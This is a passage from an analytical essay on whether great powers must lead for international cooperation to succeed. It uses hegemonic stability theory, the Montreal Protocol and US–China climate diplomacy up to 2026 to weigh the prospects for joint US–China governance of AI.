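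Suppose that each unit costs 10, and that the leader gains 12 per unit and a smaller state gains 3. The leader pays for one unit and nets 2, while the smaller state gets 3 for free, for a total of 5. Later the leader's gain falls to 7 per unit and the other state's rises to 6, so neither will act alone. If each pays for one unit, the leader nets 4 and the other state 2, for a total of 6, and the world gets two units instead of one. If they fail to cooperate, it gets none. The leader's decline therefore raises both the possible gains from cooperation and the damage if it fails.

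*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of joint leadership by great powers, argues that a few strong states with worldwide interests can together stabilise a crisis, but only if some institution shapes their behaviour. Without one, they still face mistrust, poor information and the temptation to break promises.

### How rules can outlast the power that made them

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted much of the pessimists' starting point. He assumed that governments are rational and selfish, and he thought the United States had become weaker than in the 1950s and less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. Yet he expected cooperation to continue, a claim he revisited in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016).

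Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's self-interested policy happens to help the others, so none has to adjust. Governments cooperate when they change policies that conflict, or might conflict, to suit one another. By this definition, the rivalry between the United States and China does not rule out cooperation on AI, although it may make cooperation harder.

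Robert Keohane's central argument in *After Hegemony* (1984) was that states can maintain international rules more easily than they can create them. A dominant power may be crucial to creating the rules, as the United States was after 1945. Once the rules exist, governments know what others expect of them, can identify violations more easily, and don't have to negotiate every issue from scratch. A government may therefore want to keep rules that it could no longer persuade others to adopt.

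Stone and colleagues represent an institution as an investment that speeds up the game, because members discover violations and settle disputes sooner. In the two-state example, suppose that governments value next year's gains at 60 percent of this year's and need a year to discover that the other side has stopped cooperating. Cooperation fails because 60 percent is below the required two thirds. If an institution cuts the delay to six months, each state compares today's gains with gains half a year away, which it values at about 77 percent of today's. Cooperation can then last, although neither government has become more patient or more generous.

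The euro crisis partly supports Keohane. In mid-2012 Eichengreen and DeLong warned that Europe was repeating the crisis of 1931, with Germany unwilling to act as a stabiliser and the European Central Bank believing that it lacked the authority to do so. Weeks later the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to save the euro, and the bank's offer to buy the bonds of troubled governments calmed the markets. An institution had filled the role that Kindleberger assigned to a dominant state. But the bank could create money and the German government tolerated its decision, whereas no international body has comparable powers over AI.

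Trade is a harder test, because the former leader has turned against the rules. Miles Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, observes that other countries responded to the American tariffs of 2025 by negotiating new trade agreements with one another, rather than with a round of protectionism like that of the 1930s. After Washington disabled the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), some members set up their own substitute. The WTO is much weaker than before, but trade has held up better than Kindleberger's account suggests.

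Keohane's argument is less encouraging for AI. He was writing mainly about rich market economies, most of them American allies, that negotiated continually over trade, money and energy. The United States and China have no such habit of cooperation on AI and few shared rules to preserve. Keohane argued that states can create a regime without a hegemon, but he expected this to work only if a small number of them could monitor one another. In AI the number is small enough, since two states could achieve most of what is needed, but the monitoring condition is harder to meet. He also noted that new regimes usually grow out of old ones, which suggests that Washington and Beijing would do better to extend an existing arrangement than to design a new world authority.

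### Leaders that coerce or serve themselves

Calling dominance "leadership" can make it sound generous. Snidal separates a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon provides a benefit that others enjoy, from a coercive one, in which it forces others to contribute. When the hegemon declines, small states lose a benefactor in the first version, but in the second they may also escape unwelcome demands.

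The open trade and stable currencies of the American economic order after 1945 helped many countries, but Keohane also describes American pressure on Britain. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own hold on Middle Eastern oil. This made it harder for Britain to resist American plans, including a trading system that threatened the trade preferences within its empire. Some British supporters of the agreements with the United States saw them as an expensive necessity. Keohane concludes that a regime can benefit its creators without improving the world's welfare, particularly if it harms outsiders.

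Robert Gilpin argued that dominant powers build their own interests into the institutions they create. John Conybeare thought that a hegemon might have the strongest incentive to exploit weaker countries. Joanne Gowa replied that a hegemon that expects to deal with those countries for a long time has a reputation to protect. Her argument depends on the hegemon's government caring about the distant future, and a leader who wants results before the next election may not.

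A leading state in AI might behave the same way. It could define "dangerous" models so that the rules burden foreign competitors more than its own companies, or demand inspections abroad that it refused at home. Other governments would have good reason to resist, even if they shared its fears about safety. Joint leadership by the United States and China would not remove this problem, because the two could agree on real precautions and also on terms that kept everybody else dependent on their technology.

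The decline of a leader also changes what kind of agreement is possible. In Stone and colleagues' model, the largest state decides how much effort to ask of others, knowing that less committed states will stay out if it asks too much. A very powerful leader tends to build institutions and form a small group whose members each contribute a lot, while a weaker one gathers a larger group whose members each contribute less. For AI, this points towards declarations with many signatures and few obligations. However, the model has a single leader, so it fits a world led by the United States better than one shared by two rivals.

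### Three kinds of leadership

In theories of hegemony, leadership follows from a state's size. In 1991 the political scientist Oran Young instead studied what individuals do when governments bargain over a new institution, and he distinguished three kinds of leadership.

*Structural leadership* uses material power to influence a negotiation. A government may offer money or access to its market, or threaten to withdraw them. *Entrepreneurial leadership* relies on negotiating skill, as when a diplomat chooses which issues to put forward, finds a formula that the parties can accept and brokers the deal. *Intellectual leadership* works through ideas, as when a scientist or economist changes how governments understand a problem and which solutions they consider.

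Of the three kinds of leadership, only structural leadership usually needs a great power, though a smaller state may have leverage over one issue, as the Netherlands does over the machines that make advanced chips. An official from a small country can broker an agreement, and a researcher with no government post can supply the idea behind it. Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons combined a persuasive idea with patient diplomacy, but the superpowers were needed to get their allies to agree.

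Material power does not guarantee success either, so Young stressed how different leaders work together. The United States took part in the negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but never ratified it, and the convention came into force in 1994 without American membership. In AI, scientists might identify a danger and a smaller state might host the talks, but only the American and Chinese governments could commit their countries to a limit.

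### The return of the argument in 2025–2026

In 1973 Kindleberger hoped that the United States would lead again, that Europwould take over, or that governments would give real authority to international institutions. He thought the last was the best solution and the least likely. He feared that the United States and Europe would compete for leadership, that one would be unable to lead and the other unwilling, or that each would block the other without offering a programme of its own. Recent writers have discussed China in the role he gave Europe. In 2017 Joseph Nye popularised the phrase "Kindleberger trap" for the danger that a rising China would do too little to supply public goods as American leadership faded.

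At the start of 2025, Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *What happens when no one's in charge* that we live in a "G-Zero" world, in which no country or group of countries is both willing and able to set a global agenda and keep order. In his view, the United States is still strong enough to lead but no longer wants to, while China could not lead even if it wanted to, because it lacks legitimacy abroad and has economic troubles at home. This reverses the positions of the 1930s, when Britain, the old leader, was too weak to lead and the United States, the rising power, was unwilling. He thinks America's allies are too weak politically to take its place and developing countries are too divided.

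Bremmer's account fits general world order better than it fits AI. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones despite China's economic troubles, so Beijing has enough power to determine whether an agreement on AI succeeds or fails. That does not establish whether other states would accept its lead. Bremmer also expects disorder without a leader, but Snidal's work on small groups and Keohane's on institutions give reason to doubt this.

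In *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap*, Marco Buti and Moreno Bertoldi (2026) think that a G2, in which the United States and China manage world affairs together, might avoid a war between them but still leave the world without financial stability, action on climate change or a system of common rules. They wrote after a summit in May 2026 at which Xi asked Trump whether their countries could escape the "Thucydides trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to go to war. They argue that neither leader intends to pay for goods that everyone shares, because Trump wants to extract resources from other countries and Xi wants to make them dependent on China. They look instead to Europe and a coalition of middle powers.

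This is a useful warning against treating good relations between Washington and Beijing as proof of leadership. Two states can agree not to fight over AI without doing anything for countries that suffer from its misuse. But the warning applies less to dangers that threaten the two powers themselves. In the worked example, a state that gains 12 from a unit supplies it out of self-interest, and both governments might similarly gain enough from keeping biological weapons away from terrorists to act out of self-interest. Generosity matters more for goods that mostly benefit others, such as help for poorer countries that cannot test AI models themselves.

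Kahler sees a danger in governments that actively dismantle the institutions that supply public goods, which the older theories mostly left out. Those theories focused on states that enjoy public goods without contributing. In the worked example, the worst a state can do is keep its 10. A state that wrecks an existing institution also removes units that others have provided, and a k-group would have to replace those before it could add any.

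He also doubts that the great powers can lead together, because they trust each other too little and their leaders face few checks at home, which makes their promises less credible. But he thinks narrower cooperation on AI is possible, because he counts its risks among the "dilemmas of common aversion", in which both sides mainly want to avoid the same outcome. For example, once the captains of two ships on a collision course know which way each will turn, neither gains by turning the other way, so the rule needs little enforcement. The same is true of a procedure for telling a rival that an AI system has escaped control. A promise to hold back a profitable or militarily useful model would need more enforcement, because each side could still gain by breaking it.

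## The ozone treaties, 1974–2021

A promise to hold back a profitable product needs enforcement, and the ozone treaties are the best-known case of governments managing to enforce one. Between 1987 and 2010, the treaties ended nearly all reported production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Every country has joined them.

### From a chemical finding to a treaty

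In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. American consumers began buying fewer aerosol sprays before their government acted. This made the sprays less profitable and weakened the industry's opposition to regulation. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978.

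The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required its members to take "appropriate measures" but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The protocol required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries that used little ten more years. The affected American industries were worth more than $350 billion in today's money, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance*.

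The United States led by pushing for stricter controls than others wanted. In late 1986 its negotiators proposed phasing out almost all CFCs, while the European Community, whose companies exported much of their output, preferred to cap production. American diplomats lobbied foreign capitals, and members of Congress proposed restricting imports from countries that did too little. This was structural leadership in Oran Young's sense, but others led in different ways. Molina and Rowland supplied the idea that CFCs deplete ozone, and Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian head of the UN Environment Programme, brokered much of the compromise.

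*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) attributes the American position to the costs and benefits the government expected at home. The expected benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, far exceeded the cost of replacing the chemicals. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that they even justified action by some influential states alone. Britain saw a less favourable balance and was slower to agree. The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that governments may act for reasons other than costs and benefits, and consumers' willingness to give up their spray cans gives his objection some support.

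American producers came to accept international limits for commercial reasons. They had lost most of their aerosol market while European firms kept theirs, and a lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing Washington towards further rules. An international limit would at least bind their competitors too. In September 1986 the industry's lobby group accepted limits on growth, and DuPont, the largest producer, indicated that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont did not commit to a full phase-out until March 1988. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, adds that the firms that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to make their replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

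### How the treaty enforced itself

No world government punishes states that ignore a treaty, and any state may stay out or withdraw. The economist Scott Barrett therefore looks for treaties that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1998) argues that the main difficulty is deterring free riders, more than making members comply.

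Self-enforcing treaties tend to be small. Suppose there are ten countries, giving up CFCs costs each country 10, and every country gains 4 from each one that does so. Three members form a k-group, the smallest group that benefits from acting without the others, because each gains 12 at a cost of 10. If one left, the other two would quit as well, since each would gain only 8, so no member has a reason to leave. A fourth member could leave and still benefit from the other three's efforts. The treaty therefore stays at three members, and the other seven countries benefit without giving up CFCs.

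The Montreal Protocol changed this calculation by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. Suppose that trade in these goods with each other country is worth 3. A member now loses its trade with every outsider, and an outsider loses its trade with every member. Ruhr University Bochum (2021), in lecture notes on Barrett's work, gives a model of this form. With the invented numbers above, a country's payoffs are:

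| Other countries that have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −33 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 9 |

Without the ban, a country is always better off by 6 if it stays out, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, a country is better off joining once six others have joined. This turns the game into an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one with no members and one with all ten, and every country prefers the second.

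In general, let *N* be the number of countries, *s* what a country saves by staying out and *g* the value of its trade with each other country. Joining pays when the number of other members exceeds

(*N* − 1)/2 + *s*/(2*g*)

This is the tipping point, 5.5 in the example. It falls as trade becomes more valuable, but never below half of the other countries, so a lone leader cannot start the process by imposing a ban on everyone else. The leader would only cut itself off (the −33 in the first row).

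The protocol dealt with this danger by binding nobody until at least 11 parties, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret such a minimum as a way of getting countries past the tipping point together.

Members never had to impose the trade ban on a state that refused to join. Barrett thinks outsiders believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out: without a ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications caused later ones, as the theory predicts. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler were more sceptical, arguing that the early cuts in emissions were close to what countries would have made voluntarily. Both findings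 can be true, since self-interest may explain why the richest countries moved first, and the trade ban may explain why others followed.

Trade threats do not always work so well. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, countries with the right to retaliate are more likely to remain in a prisoner's dilemma, and even if an assurance game results, they may settle on the worse outcome. The two economists then ran laboratory experiments in which groups voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Groups tried the link more often when a single player could impose it than when a majority had to agree, but they coordinated less reliably and were worse off on balance.

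### Paying China and India to join

The ban alone gave developing countries little reason to join, since they had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first. India was planning to expand its CFC production, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

In London in 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poor countries the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. The United States had resisted the idea until shortly before the meeting. The donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and neither group can outvote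 the other. By 2009 donors had contributed more than $2.5 billion.

Barrett argues that the fund and the ban depended on each other. The payments covered a poor country's losses from joining, and the ban penalized it for staying out. Payment also made the threat look fairer. In the example, a country would gain by joining once six others had joined, or once five had if the fund covered half its cost. The sums were small for the donors, however, because the substitutes were cheap.

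### Sunnylands and Kigali

One group of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), did not harm ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. From 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed every year to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol. More than 110 other countries supported the proposal, but China, India and Brazil blocked it.

In *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, Hart (2013) attributes China's resistance to its chemical industry and a divided bureaucracy. State-owned companies had invested heavily in HFC plants that they could not convert to other products. At one of them, Sinochem Lantian, profits from HFCs and other substitutes rose 48 percent between 2010 and 2011. The powerful planning commission regulated HFCs as greenhouse gases, but the environment ministry led China's delegation on ozone and was too weak to confront the industry.

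On 8 June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to use the protocol's "expertise and institutions" to phase down HFCs. A global phase-down could avoid the equivalent of about 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, roughly two years of the world's emissions at the time, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013). That September the two presidents backed a formal negotiating group whose agenda included an amendment to the protocol (White House, *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*, 2013).

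Durwood Zaelke of IGSD, an environmental group, said in 2013 that the deal made a phase-down "all but inevitable". Countries still took three years to agree on one, largely because India and other hot countries wanted more time and money. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 set separate timetables. Rich countries began to cut their consumption in 2019, China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and India and several others have until 2028 to do so. China accepted the amendment in 2021 and the US Senate approved it in 2022.

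This is one of the clearest tests of bilateral leadership, and the result is favourable with some qualifications. The presidents moved China from blocking an agreement to negotiating one, which a coalition of 110 countries had failed to do. But Hart's own account attributes much of the change to other causes. Japan, Europe and the United States were already considering national restrictions, which threatened Chinese air-conditioner exports, and China's cabinet had told the planning commission to control HFC emissions. The two governments also had a working treaty to amend, with a fund and a record of success. This fits Keohane's expectation that states can extend existing rules more easily than create new ones.

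### Tracing illegal CFC-11 from the air

Countries reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, after the worldwide phase-out date of 2010. Its concentration in the air should therefore have fallen faster and faster. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, at an American government laboratory, reported that the decline had slowed and that emissions had been rising since about 2012. They could not identify the country responsible from their measurements.

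*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind carried polluted air past them, and the study used weather-driven computer models to work out where that air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. The main sources were in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

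The increase in CFC emissions from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries out of range of any suitable station. The Conversation (2019) cites this gap in coverage as a reason to expand the network. The measurements could not identify the industry responsible, but the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* refers to separate reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* that pointed to Chinese foam makers. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level.

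Foreign scientists caught a violation that China's official figures had missed, without entering a Chinese factory. This avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control, because sampling the air on a Japanese island reveals nothing about Chinese defences. But it was slow, with about six years between the start of the rise in emissions and the study that located it. The exposure probably helped to end the violations, although Beijing also had its own reasons to stop factories from breaking Chinese law.

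### How far the comparison with AI holds

Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, the science soon became hard to dispute, and companies could replace CFCs at modest cost. Refrigerators still kept food cold with a different coolant, but a government that holds back an advanced AI model gives up some of its capabilities and may have no equally capable, safer model to replace it.

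CFCs and advanced AI both have few producers and many users. The Montreal Protocol could control CFCs through a small number of chemical companies without policing every refrigerator owner, and governments could likewise regulate a few AI developers and chip makers. DuPont at first opposed controls on CFCs but later supported international ones. AI companies that can afford extensive testing might similarly support an international requirement that burdens their rivals equally, particularly if they expect regulation at home anyway. Developers that publish their models' weights would have less to gain, because they cannot recall or fix a model that fails a later test.

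A state that cheated on the ozone treaty earned some money from cheap foam but gained no military advantage, whereas cheating on a limit on AI might give a state a lead in cyberattacks or weapons design. In the model this makes *s*, the saving from staying out, much larger, so the trade at stake would have to be worth far more to persuade a state to join. Chip controls are the obvious way to apply trade pressure, but China could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

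The trade ban drew in the remaining countries once the main producers had agreed. If the United States and China had a joint agreement on AI, they could similarly deny chips and models to countries that stayed outside it, and most would probably join. But such a ban could not bring about the initial agreement between the United States and China, because neither would face a large group of members whose trade it could not do without.

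## Climate agreements with and without joint US–China leadership, 1992–2026

Climate change is the closest thing to a test of whether the world needs the United States and China to lead together. They are the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and since 1992 their governments have opposed each other in climate negotiations, led them jointly, stopped cooperating, partly resumed and stopped again. It is a very imperfect test, because there are only a few periods to compare and clean energy became much cheaper over the same years.

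### Kyoto, 1992–2005

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change committed its members to prevent dangerous warming but set no binding limits on emissions. The US Senate approved it by 92 votes to none, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it.

This agreement at home ended with the first attempt at binding limits. In 1995 the members decided that only rich countries would have to accept new limits, as China and other developing countries had demanded. The Senate responded on 25 July 1997 by voting 95 to 0 for a resolution on the terms for joining any such treaty (*Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). A Senate speech from later that year, archived on GovInfo, gives the two conditions: a treaty must not exclude developing countries, and it must not seriously harm the American economy.

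The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 did not meet the first condition. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008–2012, but set no comparable requirement for China or India. President Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Sunstein attributes both this refusal and American support for the ozone treaty to the costs and benefits of each agreement. He used one estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits.

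The American refusal to ratify delayed the Kyoto Protocol by years. The protocol could take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 percent and Russia for 17 percent, so the other industrialised countries could reach only 47 percent together. This gave Russia a veto, and it did not ratify until late 2004. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

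The countries that remained bound by Kyoto targets met them collectively, partly because heavy industry had collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. World emissions kept rising. The protocol did not limit emissions from the United States or from China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006.

### Copenhagen, 2009

President Obama and most of the more than 100 other leaders who came to Copenhagen in December 2009 wanted an agreement. On the last evening, Obama settled a text with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Under this Copenhagen Accord, each country would list its own target. Rich countries promised $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. The United States offered to cut its emissions by 17 percent from the 2005 level by 2020. China offered to emit 40 to 45 percent less carbon dioxide per unit of economic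 output, which allowed its total emissions to grow. The two had quarrelled over whether foreigners could review China's figures, and they compromised on "international consultations and analysis".

Several governments, including those of Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, then refused to accept a text that a handful of others had written. The UN climate conference decides by consensus, so it only "took note" of the accord. A year later, in Cancún, the members adopted most of its contents.

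The United States and China reached an agreement at Copenhagen, but it was not enough because they had opposed each other for most of the conference and settled only in its final hours. That left no time to persuade anyone else.

### The joint announcement and Paris, 2014–2016

The two countries began preparing for the next attempt a year in advance. On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, Obama and Xi Jinping promised to work together toward a 2015 Paris agreement that would apply to all countries (White House, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*, 2014). According to the White House's accompanying *FACT SHEET*, the United States would cut its net emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and about 20 percent of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. Together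 the two countries produced more than a third of the world's emissions.

China's promise mattered because it was the country's first target for total emissions. The announcement also addressed the dispute that had wrecked Kyoto. Developing countries had interpreted the 1992 convention's phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a permanent division between rich countries with obligations and poor ones without. The two presidents added "in light of different national circumstances", so that a country's duties could change as it grew richer. Negotiators put the same wording into a UN decision the following month and into the Paris Agreement a year later. A second joint statement, in September 2015, supported common reporting rules with flexibility for developing countries that need it, and negotiators included this in the Paris Agreement too.

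The Paris Agreement of 12 December 2015 aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Every country must submit a target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it has no legal duty to achieve the target. This design suited Obama, who could not have won the two-thirds Senate majority needed to approve a treaty. Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia, told Carbon Brief that Obama treated Paris as an agreement that contained no binding obligations and that he could join on his own authority. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers found that the text required rich countries to adopt economy-wide targets, using "shall" where they had expected "should". The French hosts corrected the word before countries adopted the agreement.

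The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016. To enter into force, the agreement required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of world emissions, and these two accounted for about 38 percent. The agreement passed the threshold on 5 October, with just under 57 percent, and entered into force on 4 November, less than 11 months after its adoption. Without the American share of 18 percent, the total on 5 October would have been about 39 percent. Other countries could eventually have made up the difference, but almost certainly not before the American election on 8 November.

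### Exit, return and suspension, 2017–2024

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Members cannot give notice of withdrawal in their first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the United States was outside the agreement only from 4 November 2020 until Biden rejoined in February 2021. No other country withdrew. In 2018 the members agreed on most of the agreement's detailed rules. In September 2020 Xi promised that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. This was a larger commitment than the one he had made with Obama, and he made it with no American counterpart.

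American funding was harder to replace. Obama had promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poor countries cut emissions and adapt, and had paid $1 billion when Trump stopped the payments. Rich countries first reached their goal of providing $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late.

The United States and China resumed some of their earlier climate cooperation under Biden. They issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow conference in November 2021. In August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington, along with several military and law-enforcement contacts, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. Meanwhile, the wider UN process continued, and members agreed in Egypt that month to create a fund for countries damaged by climate change.

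In November 2023 the United States and China issued the Sunnylands statement. They promised that their 2035 climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, and they supported tripling global renewable energy capacity by 2030. A month later, at the UN climate conference in Dubai, all parties endorsed the tripling and made their first call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The statement probably helped, but the G20 group of large economies had already backed the tripling in September.

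### The second American exit, 2025–2026

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement for a second time. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2026 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. According to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*, only Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside the agreement, and no other country has ever left it.

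On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, as part of a wider retreat from international bodies. The formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), followed on 27 February and takes effect a year later. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a bigger step than either exit from Paris, because the convention is the main forum for climate negotiations. A country outside the convention cannot belong to the Paris Agreement either. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin using the Senate's 1992 vote or would need a new two-thirds majority.

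The practical loss was smaller than the symbolic one, because Washington had already stopped attending the convention's meetings, reporting US emissions and paying into the core budget. It normally provided about 22 percent of that budget, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists agreed to cover the shortfall. They could not replace the $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund that Trump had cancelled.

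The November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, ended with an agreement even though the United States sent no official delegation. Governments called for rich countries to at least triple their funding for climate adaptation by 2035, but left fossil fuels out of the agreement after resistance from Saudi Arabia and other Arab states, according to the Sunday Times' *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025).

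A year later, in Antalya, Turkey, the compromise failed. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that talks overran by almost 50 hours. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a final declaration that did not mention fossil fuels. Turkish officials gave a different account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to trade provisions.

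The conference still adopted 46 decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, including rules for carbon markets and a new structure for the Adaptation Fund. But members set no baseline for the promised tripling of adaptation money, so the promise doesn't commit them to a specific sum. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) puts new pledges to the Adaptation Fund at about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029.

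### What happened to projected warming

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' policies and pledges with the Paris goals. Its projections for this century, in degrees above pre-industrial temperatures, are:

| Year of the estimate | If current policies continue | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | just below 4 | about 3.5 |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 2.6–2.8 |
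| 2025 | 2.8 | 2.3–2.5 |
| 2026 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The 2015 figure for policies comes from a later estimate reported by Tandon and Keating (2025) in *UNEP*, and new methods account for part of each year's change. Even so, expected warming fell by more than a degree in a decade, mostly during years when the United States was absent or on poor terms with China.

The projection based on national pledges worsened in 2026. UNEP attributed this to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). But Trump had abandoned the American target long before UNEP removed it from the totals, so the withdrawal changed total pledges more than the course of emissions. The projection under current policies did not change. American policy did affect emissions, however. Emissions rose in 124 countries in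 2025, and the United States accounted for 70 percent of their combined increase.

### How much did the two governments cause?

Participants give the two governments a large share of the credit. Todd Stern, Obama's chief climate negotiator, makes relations with China central to his memoir *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2024). In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, called the United States "instrumental" in creating both the convention and the Paris Agreement. Stern has reason to view his own work favorably, and Stiell was trying to persuade Washington to stay. The treaty's use of wording from the joint announcement is better evidence because anyone can compare the texts.

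The pledge-based design offers a rival explanation. States join readily when they choose their own obligations and face no penalty for missing them, so nearly universal membership may be weak evidence that leadership mattered. The timing supports this view, since countries had agreed in 2011 to negotiate a treaty for all and in 2013 to submit national pledges, before the joint announcement. But the United States and China had shaped that design. Each had insisted at Copenhagen on setting its own target, and the United States would have stayed out of a treaty with binding targets, as it had stayed out of Kyoto.

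French diplomacy explains more about the Paris conference itself. In Copenhagen in 2009, the Danish hosts had lost the trust of many delegations when a draft they had prepared privately leaked. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, and his chief negotiator, Laurence Tubiana, consulted widely for a year and invited heads of government to the opening rather than the chaotic end. Small island states won the reference to 1.5°C, an effort that neither the United States nor China had led. These efforts help to explain why nearly 200 governments accepted the text, but France could not have settled the dispute between rich and developing countries if the United States and China, the largest members of the two camps, had still been fighting over it.

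Falling prices best explain what happened after Paris. The price of solar panels fell by about four fifths between 2009 and 2015, and kept falling. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the 2026 UNEP report finds that solar capacity grew seven times faster than was forecast in 2015. German subsidies and Chinese factories had driven much of the fall in prices, and neither depended on a deal between Obama and Xi.

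China's commitment raises the same doubt. Coal smoke was polluting its cities and its companies were becoming the main suppliers of solar panels, so it had reasons to use less coal whatever the United States did. In 2011, researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had already projected that Chinese emissions would level off around 2030. UNEP's 2025 report put the likely peak in 2025, five years ahead of the original target, although NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) cites preliminary data showing that Chinese emissions rose that year. If China does meet its target years early, it probably did not give up much to make the promise.

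Joint leadership therefore seems to have mattered most for reaching the Paris Agreement and bringing it quickly into force, and less for the emissions that followed. Even its effect on the agreement is easy to overstate, because the two governments led together only when both already favoured action at home, which might have made the agreement easier to reach anyway.

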